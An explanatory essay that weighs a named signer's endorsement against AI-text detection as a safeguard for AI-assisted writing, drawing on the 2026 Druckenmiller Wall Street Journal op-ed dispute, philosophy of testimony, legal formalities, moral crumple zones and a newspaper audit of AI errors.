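# Signing AI-assisted text: is a named person's endorsement a better safeguard than detecting machine writing?

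## What does a signature on a text say, and what does a detector say?

AI-assisted text is text that a person publishes or submits after a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has drafted, rewritten or edited some or all of it. Detection software, hidden marks in a model's output and labels are all attempts to show whether a model wrote a text, and how much of it. A signature is the traditional way to identify a person who has reviewed the text and will answer for it if it turns out to be false. People who think the signature is the better safeguard argue that accountability requires a person, and that once someone has taken responsibility, it matters little which program wrote the sentences. Others think a signature is worth very little on a text the signer could not be bothered to write.

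### The Druckenmiller op-ed

In August 2026 people argued about both questions over an op-ed (an opinion piece by an outside contributor) on government bonds. The Wall Street Journal ran "Let the Bond Market Speak" on Monday 24 August under the name of Stanley Druckenmiller, the billionaire investor who founded Duquesne Capital. It attacked the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market to hold down yields. Bessent had once worked with Druckenmiller under George Soros, so the piece would have been news on Wall Street anyway. Then readers noticed the prose. The sentence "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management" has a rhythm that many people now associate with chatbots, and Dupré (2026) recounts in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that commenters were soon posting results from Pangram, a commercial detector.

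The economist Claudia Sahm posted a Pangram test that put the AI share of Stanley Druckenmiller's Wall Street Journal op-ed at 100 percent, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. "Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller told the Washington news outlet. He said he now writes everything with it and compared it to using a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He did not see why any of this was relevant: "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

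The score and the denial conflict less than they seem to, because a detector works only from the finished text. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an afternoon, throws away nine drafts and keeps the tenth has contributed a good deal, but may still get the same score as someone who typed a single request. Druckenmiller may also have written some of the sentences himself, in which case Pangram was wrong about those. Outsiders can't tell from the score which of these happened.

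Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, did not apologise or add a note. In a statement he called AI "a fact of modern life" and said the question for the paper was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. He judged that Druckenmiller met both conditions, since the paper had dealt with him for years and "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion". Gigot then wrote a column on the affair, which Roush (2026) quotes at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. He pointed out that many politicians and chief executives employ speechwriters, and asked whether tightening a piece with AI was so different. "What matters is the ultimate argument the author makes and stands behind," he wrote. He was also doubtful about disclosure and, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, wondered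 whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot.

Yet the same column forbids the Journal's own opinion staff to let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that the staff are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose". So Gigot cares what produced the words when the writer is a professional, but asks only that an outside contributor's argument be their own. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the paper's union raised concerns about the precedent this set.

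Few of the critics disputed that the opinion was Druckenmiller's. The tech investor Jason Calacanis, quoted in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026), called it "unforgivable" for a public figure to publish an AI-generated piece without telling readers so in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that audiences want to know whether they are looking at human writing. These complaints are about the text's origin, so Gigot's assurance that the message was sincere doesn't answer them, and a Pangram score of 100 percent doesn't rebut that assurance. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, thought the only question that would last was whether the writing is any good. Some readers debated whether the Journal's editors had a duty to stop such a piece (Fortune, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery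 Slop* (2026) faulted the paper and excused the investor, who had probably assumed that an editor would object if there were a problem.

The columnist Spiers raises an objection that does apply to Gigot's defense. In *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, she argues that abstract thought relies on language, so a person who hands over the words also hands over the structure of the argument. If she is right, the fact that a machine wrote a text is evidence against the claim "it's my message". But the op-ed is a weak test of her point, because she calls its thesis the long-held consensus of Wall Street, which Druckenmiller very likely believed without a chatbot's help.

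Much of the disagreement is about what readers take a byline to mean. Spiers says readers will assume that the person who signs an op-ed wrote it. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter is quoted in Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), thinks readers roughly understand how op-eds by presidents and chief executives are produced, and so have less need of disclosure. Druckenmiller therefore broke an unspoken promise about how his text was written if Spiers is right about readers, but not if Tofel is. Kennedy accepts the comparison with ghostwriting but concludes that newspapers should disclose both ghostwriters and AI. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) likewise treats AI as a replacement for the junior staffer who used to write such pieces, but still calls for papers to disclose substantive use.

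### Five claims in one signature

Leaving authorship aside, a signature can carry at least five separate claims:

1. I am this person.
2. I read it.
3. I checked it.
4. I believe it.
5. I will answer for it.

Suppose the head of a water company signs an AI-drafted letter telling customers that their water is safe. Her signature may be genuine even if she never opened the file. She may have read the letter without comparing its figures for lead with the laboratory's report. She may have checked every figure and found them all correct, but signed only because the board wanted the letter sent, while privately thinking its conclusion was too optimistic. Or she may believe every word but, when a customer falls ill, blame the chatbot and refuse to discuss the letter.

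One of these claims can also be true without the others. The same woman could accept full responsibility for a letter she never read, as heads of large organisations often do. That may be enough for a customer who wants compensation, but it doesn't help one who wants to know tonight whether to drink the water, because that customer needs someone to have checked the letter.

Druckenmiller's defence covers some of this list. "My name is on the piece" is the first claim and "it's my message" is the fourth, and his remark about rejecting suggestions implies that he read the piece. Nothing in the remarks NOTUS printed shows whether he checked the numbers. Gigot vouched that Druckenmiller believed what the piece said, on the evidence that the Journal had known him for years. That is decent evidence, but an editor has nothing like it for a stranger who submits by email.

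Gigot and Tofel differ on how much of a text a signature should cover. Gigot asks the contributor to stand behind the argument, while Tofel wants editors to make sure that the signatory "stands behind every word". A person can sincerely believe an essay's argument without knowing where one of its statistics came from. This matters when a chatbot drafts the essay, because it may have supplied the statistic.

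### Endorsements and process declarations

An attestation is any statement that an identified person makes about a text so that others may rely on it. People arguing about AI often confuse two kinds. An endorsement is an attestation that the signer has reviewed the text, stands by it and will answer for it, however it was written. A process declaration is an attestation about how the text was made, such as "no AI was used" or "AI edited the language".

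Endorsement and detection both figured in two cases within three weeks of August 2026, which Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) compares. Before the Druckenmiller affair, readers also suspected AI in a Financial Times column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann. The Financial Times added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft of the column and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. It did not question whether Hausmann meant what he had published, only how the column was produced. The Journal applied no such rule to Druckenmiller, so a similar discovery did not put him in breach.

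The Washington Post requires a process declaration from guest writers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that they must confirm a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". On 9 August the Post ran a column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, that Pangram scored as entirely AI-written. Schnell replied that the essay rested on his own thinking, and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. His reply is a good endorsement, but the use he describes is hard to reconcile with the Post's wording, as is the use of a spelling checker if "editing software" is read literally.

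In November the New York Times, which bans the use of AI in drafting guest essays, published one by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, ran it through Pangram and got a figure of over 70 percent. Alpert flatly denies using AI to write the essay and says it reflects his own ideas and clinical experience. No detector can contradict the second claim, which is close to what Druckenmiller said. The first is about a past event that only Alpert witnessed. Pangram's figure is evidence against him but not proof, and the published essay contains nothing further to examine.

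The two attestations fail in different ways. An endorsement is false if the signer skipped the review or does not mean what the text asserts, and it becomes worthless if the signer later refuses to stand by it. None of this depends directly on who or what drafted the text. A process declaration is false if the text was produced some other way, and it can also fail by being vague, since "no AI" means different things to different editors. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that when the journalism site Nieman Lab put the question to opinion editors at 24 American newspapers, none of those who replied would follow the Journal. But their rules differed. The Los Angeles Times permits AI for research and forbids generated text, while USA Today accepts nothing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks. A contributor could declare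 "no AI" in good faith by one paper's standards and still break the other's rules.

A reader may also learn very little from a true declaration of how a text was written. People wrote careless and insincere op-eds for generations before AI, and they could all have truthfully signed a statement that no AI was used.

### Signals about origin

The tools that deal with provenance, meaning where a text came from and what produced it, differ mainly in who makes the signal.

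A *detector* is software that estimates from the finished text alone whether a model wrote it. Anyone can run one without the writer's consent, and at best it shows that the wording resembles what models produce. The detector Pangram reports the share of a text that it estimates to be AI-generated, and Albergotti notes that it labels a piece as AI when that share passes 80 percent. Detectors can also be used to measure how common AI text is, which signatures cannot. Karpinska, Akinode and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from the online editions of 1,500 American newspapers, and it classified about 9 percent as partly or fully AI-generated.

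A *watermark* is a statistical or hidden signal that a provider puts into its model's output to make the text recognisable later. At best, it shows that a particular provider's model produced the wording. Its absence shows little, because the text may have come from a different model or lost the signal in rewriting.

*Provenance metadata* is a record of a file's history, attached to the file by the software that created or edited it. At best, it shows what that software logged. A person who copies the text into an email leaves the metadata behind.

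A *disclosure label* is a notice in which an author, publisher or platform tells readers that AI had a part in a text. It is a process declaration addressed to the public, and it can show only what the labeller was willing or obliged to reveal. Some labels also claim that a person reviewed the text. Abu-Fadel's article, for example, ends with a notice that AI drafted it and that editors then carefully edited it, and the page names both the AI writer and the human editor. This claim of review comes fairly close to an endorsement.

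Suppose every signer is honest and every test of origin is correct. A reader who has only a signature or only a test result still lacks some information, as four simple cases show.

| Case | What an endorsement gives the reader | What a detector, watermark or label gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, human-written (a columnist's own essay) | A named person who has reviewed it and will answer for it | No sign of a model; nothing on whether anyone checked the facts |
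| Signed, machine-written (an AI-drafted op-ed that its signer reviewed) | The same: a named person who has reviewed it and will answer for it | A sign that a model wrote it; nothing on whether anyone reviewed it |
| Unsigned, human-written (an anonymous leaflet) | Nothing; there is nobody to ask | No sign of a model; still nobody to ask |
| Unsigned, machine-written (a bot's product review) | Nothing; there is nobody to ask | A sign that a model wrote it; still nobody to ask |

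## Why might it matter more who stands behind a text than what wrote it?

An unsigned text leaves the reader with nobody to ask, whether a person or a machine wrote it. People who think the signature matters more than the text's origin build on this observation, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers rely on a text partly because they can hold someone to it.
2. Nobody can hold a language model to anything.
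3. Readers can hold a person to a text if that person has reviewed and endorsed it.
4. Someone ought to answer for any text that other people will rely on.
5. So, as far as accountability is concerned, the question about an AI-assisted text is whether such a person exists.

Holding someone accountable for a text means demanding their reasons for what it says and penalizing them if it is false. They might lose money, a job, a licence or just the trust of people who know them.

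Premises 1, 2 and 3 are factual claims about why readers trust what they read, what models are like, and whether editors, employers and courts pursue people who sign false texts. Premise 3 also raises a question of value, because an employer may be able to punish a signer even when that would be unfair. Premise 4 is a value judgement, and so is the decision to care about accountability at all. A teacher who sets an essay to make her students practise thinking may accept every premise and still care mostly about who wrote the sentences.

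### Giving one's word

Premise 1 owes a good deal to philosophers' work on testimony, their term for what people learn by being told. Suppose a neighbour tells you that the pharmacy closes at six. You could treat her words as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and reason that neighbours are usually right about pharmacies. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2005) argued that this leaves out what is special about being told something. On his account, the neighbour explicitly takes responsibility for the truth of her statement, which is what makes her words a reason to believe it, and you believe her as well as the statement. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Moran later expanded it into a book, where he describes the speaker as "presenting herself as a kind of guarantor" (quoted in Lawlor 2019, *Telling as Joint Action*). He adds that she has to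 take on the responsibility freely and consciously.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, reaches a similar view by distinguishing telling someone a thing from merely asserting it within earshot. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't take this as any reason to believe it, she can feel slighted. If he only overheard her telling someone else, she has no such complaint. Hinchman explains that telling someone something invites them to trust you, which makes you responsible for what you say. If somebody challenges the man about the time, he is entitled to ask the woman for a reason, and if she has none, she has culpably misled him. Hinchman adds that people sometimes phrase things indirectly to avoid this responsibility. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a group chat under the words "ChatGPT says" does much the same, sharing the information without vouching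 for it.

On this view, how a text was drafted hardly matters. If a customer drinks the water because of a letter from the water company, he has accepted the signer's invitation to trust her, and she owes him her reasons even if a chatbot chose every word.

People also rely on many statements for which they can't hold anyone accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) lists other reasons for relying on testimony: most ordinary testimony is true, lying seldom benefits the speaker, and listeners filter out whatever sounds implausible. A driver follows a stranger's directions to a petrol station without learning the stranger's name. She could rely on a chatbot in the same way if she knew that it was usually right. The word "partly" in premise 1 allows for this. The encyclopedia also lists reputation and sanctions, and notes that they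 constrain people strongly in small communities and institutions but far less where speakers can stay anonymous. Much of what people read online comes from such speakers.

Some philosophers think Moran gives assurances too much weight. Putriningrum argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that an assurance is weak support by itself, since a listener can't be sure the speaker is really committed to her own words. Moran concedes part of this, holding that an assurance is a *good* reason for belief only if the speaker is sincere and has done what she should to find out the truth. A signature therefore gives the reader a reason to believe a text, but the strength of that reason depends on the signer's sincerity and diligence, which the reader often can't see.

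### Could anyone hold a chatbot to its word?

Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because chatbots do many of the things that people do when challenged. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements, imperfectly but to an impressive degree.

The case for the premise comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*. They argue that asserting is a practice with rules, so that only something its listeners can sanction is capable of it. As Williams and Bayne set out the account, a sanction requires three conditions:

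- Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since users know which models are reliable. Some may meet the second, because developers train them on human ratings of their answers. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but the complaints don't punish it, because it has no interests to damage. A chatbot that apologises for an invented statistic has also lost nothing. They suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything. If a later model did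 have something to lose, premise 2 would need to be reconsidered.

Readers can sometimes hold the company behind the model responsible, but the company is a poor substitute for a signer. OpenAI never saw the letter about lead in the water and told the customers nothing. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that the model itself can fill the role: a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a witness, and supplies no speaker who takes responsibility.

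Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, disagrees with those who assign responsibility for a chatbot's statements to a human proxy. He argues that statements and promises create obligations between particular speakers. If a household assistant gives its user the wrong time for a film, the user wants an apology from the assistant, and neither its owner nor its maker fits that role. Löhr concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so people must either broaden their notion of responsibility or deny that the machine is really speaking. But his examples are live conversations in which the machine addresses the listener directly. Someone who signs a text and sends it out addresses the reader herself. The responsibility gap is therefore a serious problem for a company that lets a chatbot answer customers unsupervised, but much less of one for a signed letter.

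### What a formality adds

A signature is also a formality, and lawyers have long asked why formalities are worthwhile. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller gave the standard answer in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". He argued that consideration, the common-law rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return, serves some of the same functions as a seal or a written document. CALI's casebook chapter *Bargain or Gift?* summarises the functions he identified.

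One function of a formality is to provide evidence, if a dispute arises later, that the parties made an agreement. Fuller wrote that a written document, a witness's attestation or a notary's certificate could do this. Even the *stipulatio* of Roman law could, because its ceremonious spoken exchange impressed the terms on the parties and any bystanders. A second function is to encourage caution in people who are about to bind themselves on impulse. Fuller's example was the wax seal, since melting wax and pressing a stamp into it tends to make people think about what they are doing. The third function is channelling, which means that a recognised form lets people choose to make a promise binding and lets everyone else see that they have done so. Fuller compared this to language, in which speakers also have to put their meaning into forms that others will recognise.

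Signatures on AI-assisted text perform some of these functions better than others. When an employee ticks a box marked "I have reviewed this", the company gets good evidence of who ticked it, and colleagues can tell that the text is no longer a draft. But ticking a box takes less thought than sealing a document with wax, and it may not make anyone pause. Experiments could measure how often it does. A detector's score performs none of the three functions, because nobody commits to anything when software scores a text.

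The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy explains in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* that Fuller weighed several formal and substantive considerations together and put private autonomy "first among equals". Private autonomy is roughly the idea that people should be able to bind themselves by their own choice. Moran's speaker also has to choose, which matters when an employer requires the signature.

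### Ghostwriters, speechwriters and law associates

Long before chatbots, people accepted that one person could draft a text and another could answer for it. Presidents deliver speeches their staff wrote. A law firm partner signs a brief that a junior associate drafted, and if the brief misstates the law, the judge will expect the partner to explain. Gigot relied on this tradition when he defended the Druckenmiller op-ed.

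Philosophers describe such cases as speaking by proxy. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She asks for the flour on his behalf. Williams and Bayne doubt that speaking by proxy explains chatbots in general, because an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious principal, the person for whom the proxy speaks. A signed text does have a principal, and the signature identifies that person.

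In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that a scientist who has a model write even a complete draft can, under specific conditions, resemble a senior author, the head of a research group whose junior colleagues do the writing. They conclude that either such use is legitimate or the accepted criteria for authorship need fundamental revision. This is an argument from consistency, so readers who already disapprove of absentee senior authors can choose to revise the criteria. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, call the self-sufficient writer a Romantic myth that conceals how much creative work has always depended on archives and other people's labour.

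Unlike a chatbot, a human ghostwriter has something at stake. An associate at a law firm who invents a precedent may end her career, so she has her own reasons to get the draft right. She can also tell the partner that the argument doesn't work, or refuse to write it. A partner who skims her draft is relying on someone who can be questioned and sacked, while a person who skims a chatbot's draft has no one like that to rely on. The tradition of ghostwriting therefore supports the claim that one party can draft a text and another can answer for it, but not the idea that the signer of a machine's draft may check it as lightly as a president checks a speech.

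Writers treat help from AI differently from help from a person. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes research on an "AI ghostwriter" effect, in which relying on AI makes people feel less that a text is theirs but doesn't necessarily change whether they claim it publicly. In a follow-up study, participants were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI.

### An editor's version of the argument

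Udo Schuklenk applied the argument to academic publishing in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, a July 2026 post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog. Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, reports an exponential rise in submissions across academic journals and attributes it to AI drafting. He says some authors now submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics.

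He thinks editors should not try to find out who or what wrote a manuscript, because a journal's job is to certify that it makes a competent and original contribution. Many journals already remove authors' names so that reviewers can judge the work without knowing who wrote it. He adds that editors couldn't police drafting anyway, because he considers detectors unreliable and sees no way to verify what authors report about their own use of AI. He says a journal needs a guarantor, "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who vouches for the manuscript's claims and the existence of its sources, and who faces professional penalties if either turns out to be false. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved a manuscript can be its guarantor, even if AI drafted much of it, because he attaches accountability to "the act of submission" rather than to composition. He credits the idea of a guarantor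 to Drummond Rennie of the medical journal JAMA, who argued for it with colleagues well before AI arrived.

Schuklenk's practical argument, that nobody can tell how a manuscript was produced, would fail if detectors became good enough. His argument from the purpose of journals is stronger because it would hold even if detectors were perfect.

He dismisses authors' statements about their use of AI because no editor can verify them. A guarantor's statement that she checked the references is also a self-report, but it is easier to expose if false. Anyone with a library login can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, and the guarantor is then held responsible. A false statement that no AI was used may never be discovered, because the evidence was in a chat window that the author has closed.

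Some others who reject detection don't go as far as Schuklenk. *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* (2026), a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, defends a doctoral candidate whose thesis was flagged by a detection system after a model had translated the final draft into English. The post proposes three tests for such cases: who contributed the new ideas, whether a person could understand, verify and overrule the tool, and whether someone will answer for every claim. But by the post's standard, a person may not present a core argument generated by a model as their own, however human the prose. Schuklenk would accept a paper with such an argument from a guarantor who had checked it.

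They differ largely because the post is also about credit, which Schuklenk leaves to hiring committees and funders. Credit and responsibility are separate questions, since a person can deserve little credit for a paper and still be fully answerable for it. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025) also separates the two. It grants that AIs cannot be answerable for academic papers but disputes that this settles whether they could be authors.

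### Accountability and truth

If the premises hold, accountability requires endorsement. A court can make a publisher pay damages for a text that nobody reviewed, so an injured reader may get money without an endorsement. But the reader still has nobody who can explain why anyone thought the text was true, and giving those reasons is one of the two things accountability requires.

The argument doesn't establish that an endorsed text is true, or even more likely to be true than an unsigned one. Careful people sometimes sign false statements in good faith. An anonymous leaflet can have the right bus times, and a chatbot's unsigned summary of a tax rule may well be better than one from a tired accountant. A signature could still improve accuracy indirectly if fear of consequences makes signers check the text, but this is a prediction about behaviour that the four premises don't guarantee.

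### Agreeing with a fluent draft

A person who works out an argument usually runs into its weak points. Someone who reads a polished version and agrees may never notice them, so critics say her endorsement is worth less. Spiers made a similar complaint about the op-ed, that handing over the words also means handing over the structure of the thought.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers. One lets a model construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The other develops the same argument through a long, critical dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up, and they get identical wording. Las Vergnas uses the case to argue against detectors, which can't tell the two researchers apart, but it is equally a problem for signatures, because both researchers can sign.

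Fluent drafts may also encourage the first researcher's habits. Kato (2026), who writes academic papers in English as a second language, finds in *An author's approval has a history* that AI sometimes improves the writing while making the argument worse. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of theories of collaborative writing, suggests that people who feel a text is the AI's rather than their own feel less in control and check it less for errors. If so, the drafts that most need checking may be checked the least. In work by Wasi and colleagues, cited in *AnchoredAI*, users who edited the AI's suggestions or chose among them felt more in control and more accountable, though this doesn't mean they caught more mistakes.

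A defender of signatures can reply that the difference between the two researchers shows once somebody questions them. Hinchman's teller is obliged to give a reason when asked. If a colleague asks why the third step follows from the second, the researcher who thought it through will have an answer, and the one who merely agreed will probably flounder. A signer can also come to understand the argument after it is drafted. A barrister who takes over a case the night before a hearing didn't devise the argument, but she must be able to defend it by morning.

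The reply is convincing for a thesis examination or a court hearing. It is weaker for an op-ed, because hardly any readers will get to question the signer, so they can't tell a shallow endorsement from a deep one.

### Signing what one cannot judge

Some signers read every line with care and still can't tell whether it is right. Las Vergnas, using a classification of AI use developed with Christophe Jeunesse, calls this *auxesis*, the amplification of what people can produce beyond what they could do alone, and potentially beyond their ability to assess the result. *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* gives the example of a one-click literature review, where the user often has no way to verify every citation. Worryingly, nothing prevents Schuklenk's own correspondents from signing three articles a week on unrelated subjects, though it is hard to believe that anyone is competent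 to guarantee them.

The usual reply is that signing beyond one's competence is itself a fault, and readers can hold the signer to account for it. A school principal who signs a chatbot's statistical analysis without understanding it can't excuse herself by saying she knew no statistics. She should have asked a statistician, declined to sign, or endorsed only the parts she knew about. Large scientific collaborations already face this problem, since a specialist in data analysis may not understand the hypothesis that the paper tests. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* considers, as one option, asking each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution.

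This settles who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the water company's customers. Premise 3 should therefore refer to a person who is *competent* to review the text. Readers then also need to know what the signer is qualified to judge, which they can rarely learn from a name alone. On the letter about lead, the signature of the company's chemist would be a better safeguard than the chief executive's.

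### The signer as a crumple zone

Premise 3 can also fail in the opposite way, when people hold the signer responsible too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied what happens to the people who supervise automated systems when those systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

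One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

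Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Decades of research had found that pilots' skills and awareness decline as automation takes over. Yet regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, and by that standard only the pilot could have failed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had misidentified her and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled. The safety driver, who may also have been looking at her phone, was the one prosecuted. Löhr notes that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

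The closest example to signing a text is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would decide to change lanes and the driver would have to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. An insurance company could do the same with letters. Suppose a model drafts 300 claim decisions a day and a caseworker has to approve each one under her own name. If newspapers report a wrongful refusal, the company can dismiss the caseworker, and the people who chose the model and set the quota can say that a human reviewed every letter.

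A signer can have more control than the pilots of Flight 447 had. They had to act within moments, whereas a letter stays the same for as long as someone wants to study it, and its reader can decline to sign. If the caseworker has the time, the claimant's file and permission to refuse, she has real control, and it is fair to hold her responsible for the result. If she has only 90 seconds per letter, no review takes place and premise 3 doesn't apply to her, because her employer has in effect ordered a false endorsement.

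Moran's requirement that a speaker assume responsibility freely seems to support the same conclusion, though he doesn't think pressure removes responsibility altogether. In a passage Lawlor quotes, he says that telling can be "more or less voluntary or under duress". The caseworker has still told the claimant something and bears some responsibility for it, but most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided she should sign 300 letters a day.

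The person nearest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish gives two reasons for this. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. The first reason offers less protection to someone who signs an AI-drafted letter, because the error was on the page in front of her and it will always look as though she could have caught it.

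## What does knowing that a machine wrote a text add?

If language models make more mistakes than human writers, knowing that a model wrote a letter helps people judge how likely it is to contain mistakes. This is useful both to the person who has to check the letter before signing it and to the people who receive it, no matter who signs. That is the most practical reason to care about a text's origin. Some readers also care because they want a sign that the writer took some trouble, or because they want to hear from another human being.

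### Mistakes in American newspapers

The best evidence on mistakes comes from the audit mentioned earlier, in which Pangram flagged about 9 percent of 186,000 newspaper articles. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected the articles between 15 June and 15 September 2025 for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of them as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. It flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. By topic, it flagged 16.1 percent of science and technology stories and 4.3 percent of stories about war and conflict.

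The audit also covered the opinion pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. That summer Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of their opinion pieces but only 0.71 percent of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were mixtures, and most of their authors were occasional guests rather than staff columnists. So AI writing was more common in the part of these papers where the author's name matters most.

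In the version of the audit that Russell and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, only five of 100 flagged articles disclosed any use of AI. In a fuller version, seven of 200 did.

Russell and colleagues checked 200 news articles by hand for false claims, 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found false claims in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. One article put the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, at 52 percent, when the true figure was 19 percent. Another, about the history of the newspaper it appeared in, claimed that the paper came out in print five days a week, when it comes out twice a week.

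A gap of 41 to five is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the smaller count is only five, so the ratio is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 20. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The paper doesn't describe any blinding, and reviewers who know that a model wrote an article may search it harder for invented quotations. The paper also doesn't describe matching the two groups by newspaper or topic. Small newspapers use more AI and probably have fewer editors, so some of their extra mistakes might have appeared without AI. A stronger test would compare articles from the same newspaper on the same subject, with reviewers who didn't know which ones a model wrote.

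The accuracy check also left out the mixed articles, where a reporter may well have reworked the model's draft. It left out opinion pieces too, so the figure of 8.2 doesn't apply to an op-ed like Druckenmiller's.

The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four of its eight authors as employees of Pangram, which also presents the results on its own website in *Is AI Writing the News?* A firm that sells detectors gains when people believe that AI writing is common, hidden and unreliable. As a check, the researchers ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles, and its results matched Pangram's on 88 percent. Pangram also flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when few people used chatbots to write. These checks support the figure of 9 percent but not the comparison of errors, which rests on the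 researchers' own reading of 200 articles. Random mistakes by the detector would probably have narrowed the gap in errors by mixing the two groups.

Even if the true ratio is nearer 3 than 8, it matters to anyone who relies on signatures. If editors had caught the errors before publication, the published AI-generated articles would have been as accurate as the others, and readers could have learned nothing about accuracy from their origin. Evidently, in many cases nobody caught them. A text's origin is therefore a useful warning to the extent that the people responsible for the text don't check it. Better checking is the remedy, as a defender of signatures can argue, but readers can't see whether anyone checked.

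A prominent name on a text doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it. In *Show Us the Prompts*, the philosopher Boudry (2026) describes an inaugural address that the rector of his university had used ChatGPT to write. Three of its four quotations, including one attributed to Einstein, were invented. She delivered the speech under her own name to an audience of academics. Unlike her name, the knowledge that a chatbot had drafted the speech would have given listeners a good reason to look up the quotations.

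### Effort as a signal

Boudry's main complaint about AI prose would apply even if every fact in it were correct. He argues that such prose exploits the charity that makes reading possible. Readers are patient with an obscure or surprising sentence because they assume that somebody meant something by it, and that assumption may be wrong for a chatbot's draft.

The work that went into a text used to justify some of this patience. Suppose a resident sends her local councillor six well-argued pages about a planned bypass. Before chatbots, the letter would have taken most of a weekend, so the councillor could infer that the resident cared about the bypass and had probably thought about it. Now anyone can produce six well-argued pages in a minute. If 300 letters arrive, the councillor can't read them all, and she can't tell which senders care. This also hurts the residents who did spend a weekend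 writing, because their letters look like the rest.

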